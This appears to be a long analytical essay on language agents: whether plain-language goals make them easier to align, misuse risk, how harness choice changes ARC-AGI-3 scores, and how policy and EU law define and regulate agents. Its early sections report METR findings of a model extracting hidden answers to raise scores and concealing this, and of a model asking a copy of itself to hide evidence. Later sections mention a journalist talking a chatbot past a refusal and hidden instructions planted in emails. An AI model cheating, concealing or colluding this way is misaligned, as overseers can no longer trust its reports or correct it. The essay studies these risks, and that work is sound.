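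Extracting the answer resembles flipping the Lego brick, since both improve a score without doing the task. But the Lego agent knew nothing about stacking, whereas a model that can find hidden source code can presumably understand an instruction to solve a programming problem. METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which would be odd if it had misunderstood its instructions. It more likely understood the task but tended to pursue high scores. Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks could produce this tendency, though METR's test doesn't establish its source.

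On the broad definition, these results count against the strongest version of the safety argument, that stating goals in plain language "effectively eliminates" misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals. They don't refute the weaker claim that language agents are easier to align than other systems, because METR didn't compare them with a similarly capable agent without written goals. METR also thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If a clearer instruction greatly reduced cheating, plain-language goals would have an advantage, since a developer could correct the problem by editing a sentence.

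On the narrow definition, the tested system may not be a language agent, because ReAct has no separate store of beliefs and desires. But this does little to defend the argument. A Smallville-style party planner built on GPT-5.6 Sol would fully satisfy the definition, and if it also cheated, for instance by marking a venue as booked when it wasn't, it would be a direct counterexample. There is no obvious reason to expect the planner's architecture to remove the tendency to cheat.

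Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest two precautions that address the model itself. The first is to keep the model at the level of GPT-4 and improve only the agent's memory, speed and tools. Companies have instead continued to train more capable models. The second is to have the program act only when, say, ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. This works well against random errors. If each copy independently had a 10% chance of recommending a particular bad plan, all ten would agree on it only once in ten billion cases. But the copies share the same weights, so if a situation leads the model to cheat nearly every time, all ten will probably recommend cheating.

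The evidence better supports the claim that people can read an agent's plans. METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, and describes the bad tendencies as fairly overt. METR finds this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch worse ones. It credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its decision not to train against the chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

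However, METR warns that a future model with fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Seeing a problem in a model's readable reasoning is therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but seeing none is weaker evidence that the model is safe. This weakens the case for the calculation's third step, where Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the risk by two or ten because people can detect dangerous plans.

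### Easier control for malicious users

Even if language agents are easier to align, they might not make the world safer. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts for the sake of argument that agents would follow goals stated in plain language, but objects that they would follow harmful goals too. Someone could tell an agent to spread false stories about a rival as easily as to organise a party. Easier alignment thus increases the risk that terrorists, criminals or hostile states will build harmful systems that do what they want.

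Yum also argues, more tentatively, that the harm is likely to outweigh the benefit. Some harms, such as human extinction caused by an AI-designed bioweapon, are irreversible, while no benefit is permanent in the same way. Malicious users can also move faster, because they don't wait for the approvals that a cancer-detection system needs. Causing damage is also generally easier than sustaining an improvement. Yum compares the situation to a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make, and civilisation might not have survived the discovery.

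Yum doubts that limiting access to responsible users or having models refuse harmful requests would be enough to prevent misuse. Hackers steal software, organisations can't reliably tell who will remain trustworthy, and people find ways around refusals. When a journalist's request for a phishing email failed, she soon got ChatGPT to write a convincing technical-support message urging her editor to install a system update. Readable plans could also encourage malicious users. A group afraid of losing control of an AI-designed weapon might go ahead if it could check the agent's reasoning first.

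In his reply, *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that malicious use is a serious risk and that there may be difficult trade-offs. But he points out that the original argument covers only loss of control, so Yum's objection leaves its conclusion intact. The objection instead challenges the recommendation to invest in language agents.

Kirk-Giannini also thinks Yum makes the wrong comparison. Yum weighs good and bad uses of AI against each other, but many of them, including surveillance and cancer detection, depend on computer vision or ordinary language models and would arrive even without language agents. The relevant question is how much language agents change the likelihood of each outcome. Yum's list of bad outcomes also omits loss of control, the risk that language agents are supposed to reduce. In reply to a similar point, Yum says that misaligned systems are often harmless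 and gives the example of translation software that gets a name comically wrong. But as Kirk-Giannini says, people who fear a catastrophe have much more capable systems in mind.

Yum adds to this problem by first defining language agents as AI systems that can understand and respond to natural language, which would include an ordinary chatbot. A bare model can write false news stories one at a time, so that example is weak evidence about the effect of adding stored goals and plans. The objection is more convincing for harms that require long-term planning, such as a cyberattack that has to adapt as the victim responds.

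On the milder assumptions of the original argument, language agents reduce the risk of losing control from 9.9% to 1.9%. If catastrophes from malicious use are equally bad, Yum would have to show that language agents raise the probability of such catastrophes by more than about 8 percentage points to conclude that they make things worse overall. If only a fifth of advanced systems were language agents with a risk of 0.05%, the reduction would be about 2 points, and a much smaller increase in the risk from misuse would cancel it out. A terrorist group would need only one language agent to cause harm, whereas the full safety benefit requires most advanced systems to be language agents.

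## What safety tests and laws count as an agent

Anyone who tests whether an AI system might escape control or help a criminal first has to decide what to test. For the party planner in case 3, the evaluator has at least three options:

- the bare model, which the evaluator prompts directly and gives no tools;
- the model in a standard scaffold, which the evaluator also uses for other models;
- the product as deployed, with its own tools, stored text, permissions and approval steps.

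Suppose an evaluator is worried that the planner will pay a deposit without asking the user. The bare model can only recommend paying. In a standard scaffold with a mock payment tool, the evaluator can see whether the model tries to pay. The deployed product might make that attempt harmless by blocking every payment until the user approves it. But it might also face dangers that the standard scaffold lacks, such as emails in which venue owners have hidden instructions for AI systems.

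### One model, two scores

The choice of harness can change the results substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions an AI system needs with the number that people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives OpenAI's flagship model a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

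ARC Prize uses the first harness, its standard one, for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to decide what to keep in its visible notes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

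The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At equal settings, the gap is still large:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching harnesses added 36 percentage points. The reasoning setting changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness, but by only 3 with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

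OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

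These experiments resemble an ablation of the scaffold's memory. OpenAI observed that the model followed more coherent strategies when it could see its earlier reasoning, which suggests that the memory affects more than the final score. An evaluator who used only the standard harness might underestimate how well the deployed model can pursue a goal over many steps.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness score to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter score to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score matters more to someone who wants to know whether Astra could carry out a long cyberattack, because an attacker could turn on the same features.

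Mixing the two causes problems. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over Sol. Other hidden choices in a test can also affect the result. METR found that its estimate for Sol depended on how it counted cheating.

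A test with a standard scaffold also can't replace a test of the product. According to the website of the AI Agent Index, a survey of deployed systems, testing the model alone is insufficient because the risks depend on an agent's tools and level of autonomy. But the company that trains a model often doesn't build the product, and few companies publish tests of the whole system. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents in the survey had any published safety evaluations of their behaviour as agents by the end of 2025. The researchers found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 of the survey's 30 agents.

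### Missing a system or covering too many

Evaluators can't test everything, so they may reserve their most demanding tests for agents. If the definition of an agent requires a scaffold, those tests will leave out case 6, the chat window that steers the user towards the boathouse. That omission could be serious, because AI systems that only chatted raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did.

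A very broad definition has the opposite problem. If every chatbot counts as an agent, the label no longer tells evaluators where to look first. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, 50 of them dangerous, and an evaluator has time to test 100. A narrow definition might cover 200 systems, including 40 of the dangerous ones. The evaluator would then expect to test

100/200 × 40 = 20

dangerous systems. With a definition that covers all 1,000, a random selection would include only

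100/1,000 × 50 = 5

The narrow definition does better in this example, but it would leave the ten dangerous systems outside it untested. The evaluator could reduce both problems by giving every system a short first test, such as a few fresh conversations about venues, and running longer tests only on those with worrying results.

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) narrowed 95 candidates to 30 and recorded 45 pieces of information about each. They mention another list of over 600 "agentic" products, which would have required 27,000 entries at the same level of detail. They chose partly by popularity, company size and public availability, rather than by a definition of agency alone.

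### How official and research documents define agents

Staufer and colleagues decline to define "agent", but their inclusion criteria work much like a definition. A system must operate with little oversight, pursue high-level goals, act on its environment and adapt to new tasks. In practice, it must have write access to a computer and be able to choose its tools and reliably make at least three autonomous tool calls. The environment criterion excludes systems that are "merely conversing with users".

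These criteria combine equipment with behaviour. Case 2, the fixed workflow, fails because its model doesn't choose the tools. Case 5 passes because it has tools and can use them, even though it runs its campaign entirely through chat, while case 6 fails. These verdicts ignore the requirement that a system be general-purpose, which might exclude any system that only plans parties. Thirteen of the 30 systems are business platforms, typically workflow builders with some agentic steps, so the Index can include a workflow if the model has enough freedom. The current edition describes the systems as of 31 December 2025.

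The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment published in February, puts more weight on how a system is built. It describes agents as "designed to pursue goals" and given tools such as memory and web browsers. It uses "scaffolding" for both the tools and the code that connects them to the model. In a caption, it adds that the model "has been configured to iteratively plan, reason, and use tools". Case 5 fits this description because of its design, even though that design has no effect on the steering. Case 6 lacks the tools, and case 2 lacks the repeated planning.

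Reid and colleagues' August 2026 report for the Australian government, which isn't official policy, requires an agent to have a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. They say this loop distinguishes an agent from a workflow or a prompt. Case 5 has the loop, although it doesn't use it for the boathouse campaign.

Other documents focus on abilities. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can plan, interact with its environment and "adaptively perform tasks involving multiple steps and uncertain outcomes along the way", with little or no human oversight. Case 2 fails because it doesn't adapt. Case 6 plans and adapts, but it counts only if the user is part of its environment. The glossary's examples, which are creating files, acting on the web and delegating to other agents, suggest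 a narrower idea of interaction.

Singapore's separate framework for agentic AI lists a goal set by a user as a common feature. Nobody set the goal of promoting the boathouse, so the framework's description fits case 5's party planning but not its campaign for the boathouse.

The European Commission's FAQ entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives the broadest description. It says most people agree that an agent can process information from its surroundings and respond with actions that "may interact with or affect their environment". It doesn't mention goals, adaptation or multiple steps. Case 2 probably qualifies because it takes in a guest list and sends emails. Case 6 qualifies if a chat reply counts as an action.

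The table summarises how these descriptions seem to apply.

| Source | Depends mainly on | Case 2 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | Equipment and behaviour | No | Yes | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Construction | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Reid and colleagues | Construction, specifically a loop | No | Yes | No |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Abilities | No | Yes | Unclear |
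| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Behaviour | No | Yes, as a planner | Probably not |
| European Commission | Abilities | Probably | Yes | Unclear |

All six would count case 5 as an agent because of equipment or abilities that play no part in the steering. The choice of tests therefore matters more than the label for case 5, since an evaluator could classify it as an agent, check every tool call it makes and still miss the campaign.

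### Agents under EU law

The Commission's description has no legal force as a definition. The EU AI Act doesn't define "agent", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls this a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems without constantly updating definitions as designs change. The Act's definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems that infer how to generate outputs, including content and recommendations, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Cases 2, 5 and 6 seem to meet it, because the email program generates content and the other two make recommendations.

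The same system can be subject to different rules depending on its use. According to Nannini and colleagues, which rules apply depends on the system's domain, its external actions and the people whose rights those actions affect. If the company that sells the party planner adapts it to rank applicants for catering jobs, the product will affect people's access to work and fall into a category that the Act treats as high-risk, even if little of the code has changed.

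The European Commission says that the Act's ban on harmful manipulation is particularly relevant to agents. The ban could in principle apply to both cases 5 and 6, since it doesn't depend on tools. But it covers only practices reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and a poor choice of party venue probably isn't significant harm. Since 2 August 2026, systems that interact with people or generate content have also had to follow transparency rules. The additional duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

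The law also regulates the underlying model separately from the product. A model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether the Commission judges that it poses a systemic risk, and providers of models that do have further duties. Agency can therefore matter legally even though the law does not define "agent".

This division affects who supervises the planner. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office oversees providers of general-purpose models and the systems those providers build on their own models. National authorities oversee most other systems. Two identical party planners could therefore have different supervisors if the model's developer sells one and an independent company sells the other. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal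 requests for information that month.

Guidance specific to agents remains limited, and the European Commission calls its views "only preliminary". According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft technical standards that would support the Act don't use "agent" as a category either, though they cover related matters such as autonomy, human oversight and security.

### Whether the word has become too vague

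A vague term can cause problems even where the law doesn't rely on it. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) cites two papers from the same AI conference. One uses "agents" for a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions, and the other for systems trained by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek. Benchmarks for agents may then measure different things, depending on what their creators assume an agent is. Wooldridge and Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" could become a "noise term".

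Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and keep track of its environment's state between interactions. Bent then rates qualifying systems on environmental interaction, goals, consistency over time, learning and autonomy. Bent considers the Smallville characters fairly advanced on several of these, while a robot vacuum cleaner only just reaches the threshold on most.

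Case 2 fails because its plan doesn't adapt. Case 6 is harder. Bent excludes simple chatbots because they only react and don't affect their environment. But Bent's examples of purely reactive systems include a model without longer-term conversational goals, and the system in case 6 pursues such a goal for twenty messages. It also has some record of the situation in the transcript, so the verdict depends on whether persuading someone to book a boathouse counts as changing the environment.

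Bent doesn't apply the threshold consistently either. Expert systems, which answer questions using rules written by people, fail it partly because they can't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the robot vacuum counts as an agent even though it can't improve through experience. Bent acknowledges that the ratings are qualitative and that researchers still need ways to measure them.

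Bent says researchers can use the framework voluntarily, wherever it makes their work clearer, in reply to possible objections that a stricter definition would exclude useful research or could not be enforced. Bent also asks researchers to state which dimensions they are studying, which is useful advice even for people who reject the threshold. For example, a headline that gave the harness along with each ARC-AGI-3 score would have avoided the misleading comparison between Astra and Sol.

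### Regulating agency by measuring it

Boddy and Joseph want regulators to measure agency directly. They argue that existing benchmarks mix agency with intelligence, because a system can fail a long task for lack of either ability or persistence. They propose using probes to measure preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence from a model's internal activity.

The "agency sliders" would adjust the same activity. For each dimension, a probe identifies a direction *v* in the network's internal activity *h*, and the system shifts the activity along it:

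new *h* = *h* + *α* × *v*

The number *α* sets the size and direction of the shift. A second probe measures the result, and the system adjusts *α* until the reading reaches a target between −1 and 1. For example, a regulator might want an AI system in a power station to persist with its task but ask for guidance often.

If the measurements worked, Boddy and Joseph see four uses for them:

- compulsory tests before deployment, comparable to crash tests for cars;
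- limits on agency that depend on the domain;
- insurance premiums that rise with a system's agency;
- absolute ceilings for systems that could endanger society as a whole.

The approach has an advantage in cases 5 and 6, where the model might show the same persistence with or without tools. It also doesn't rely on the model's own account of its aims. But it still needs testing, and simple edits to a model's internal activity had unreliable effects in Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments.

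Another problem is that the probes measure only the model, not the whole system. In case 2, the model could score high on persistence even though the program never gives it a chance to persist. Conversely, a scaffold that restarts a failed task a hundred times could make a system very persistent without changing the model's score. A ceiling based only on the model's score would be too strict for the first system and too lenient for the second. Regulators would have to test the deployed product as well as the model, and check that developers hadn't simply trained their models to score low on the probes.

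### Rules that do not need a definition

Regulators could also avoid deciding whether a system is an agent by writing rules about what it can do, what it has permission to do and what effects it has. For the party planner, a capability rule might require extra security for any model that can break into a venue's computers. A permission rule might require the user's approval for any payment over £100. An effect rule might forbid sellers of AI products from misleading customers about the price of a venue.

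Nannini and colleagues recommend that companies subject to EU law take a similar approach, starting with a list of the system's external actions, the data it uses, the other systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the planner, the list would include sending emails, changing calendars, handling guests' personal details and paying venues. The list for case 2 would be almost the same if the workflow also had access to the calendar and payments, even though it isn't an agent on most definitions. This seems right, because a mistaken payment costs the user the same whichever program made it.

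Permission rules work best when software outside the model enforces them. A planner whose prompt says not to spend more than £100 might still attempt a larger payment, but if the payment program refuses larger amounts, the limit holds whatever text the model produces. Nannini and colleagues identify this kind of control as a specific challenge in securing agents.

However, a list of permissions is only as complete as the developer's knowledge of what the system can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents turned an internal system into a message board, which an inventory of intended actions would have missed because nobody had planned for it. Memory causes a related problem because a planner that learns from complaints may behave differently after six months. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that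 nobody can trace.

Rules based on capability also require a choice of what to test. If a rule had applied to any model that scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have been exempt with one harness and covered with the other. The rule would have to specify the harness or require developers to use the best one available.

Effect rules are the most promising for case 6, because they apply to a chat window as much as to a planner with a bank card, but they are also the hardest to enforce. The boathouse campaign would not appear in a log of tool calls, and a user who has been persuaded may have no complaint. A regulator would have to look for the campaign by testing the system in many new conversations.
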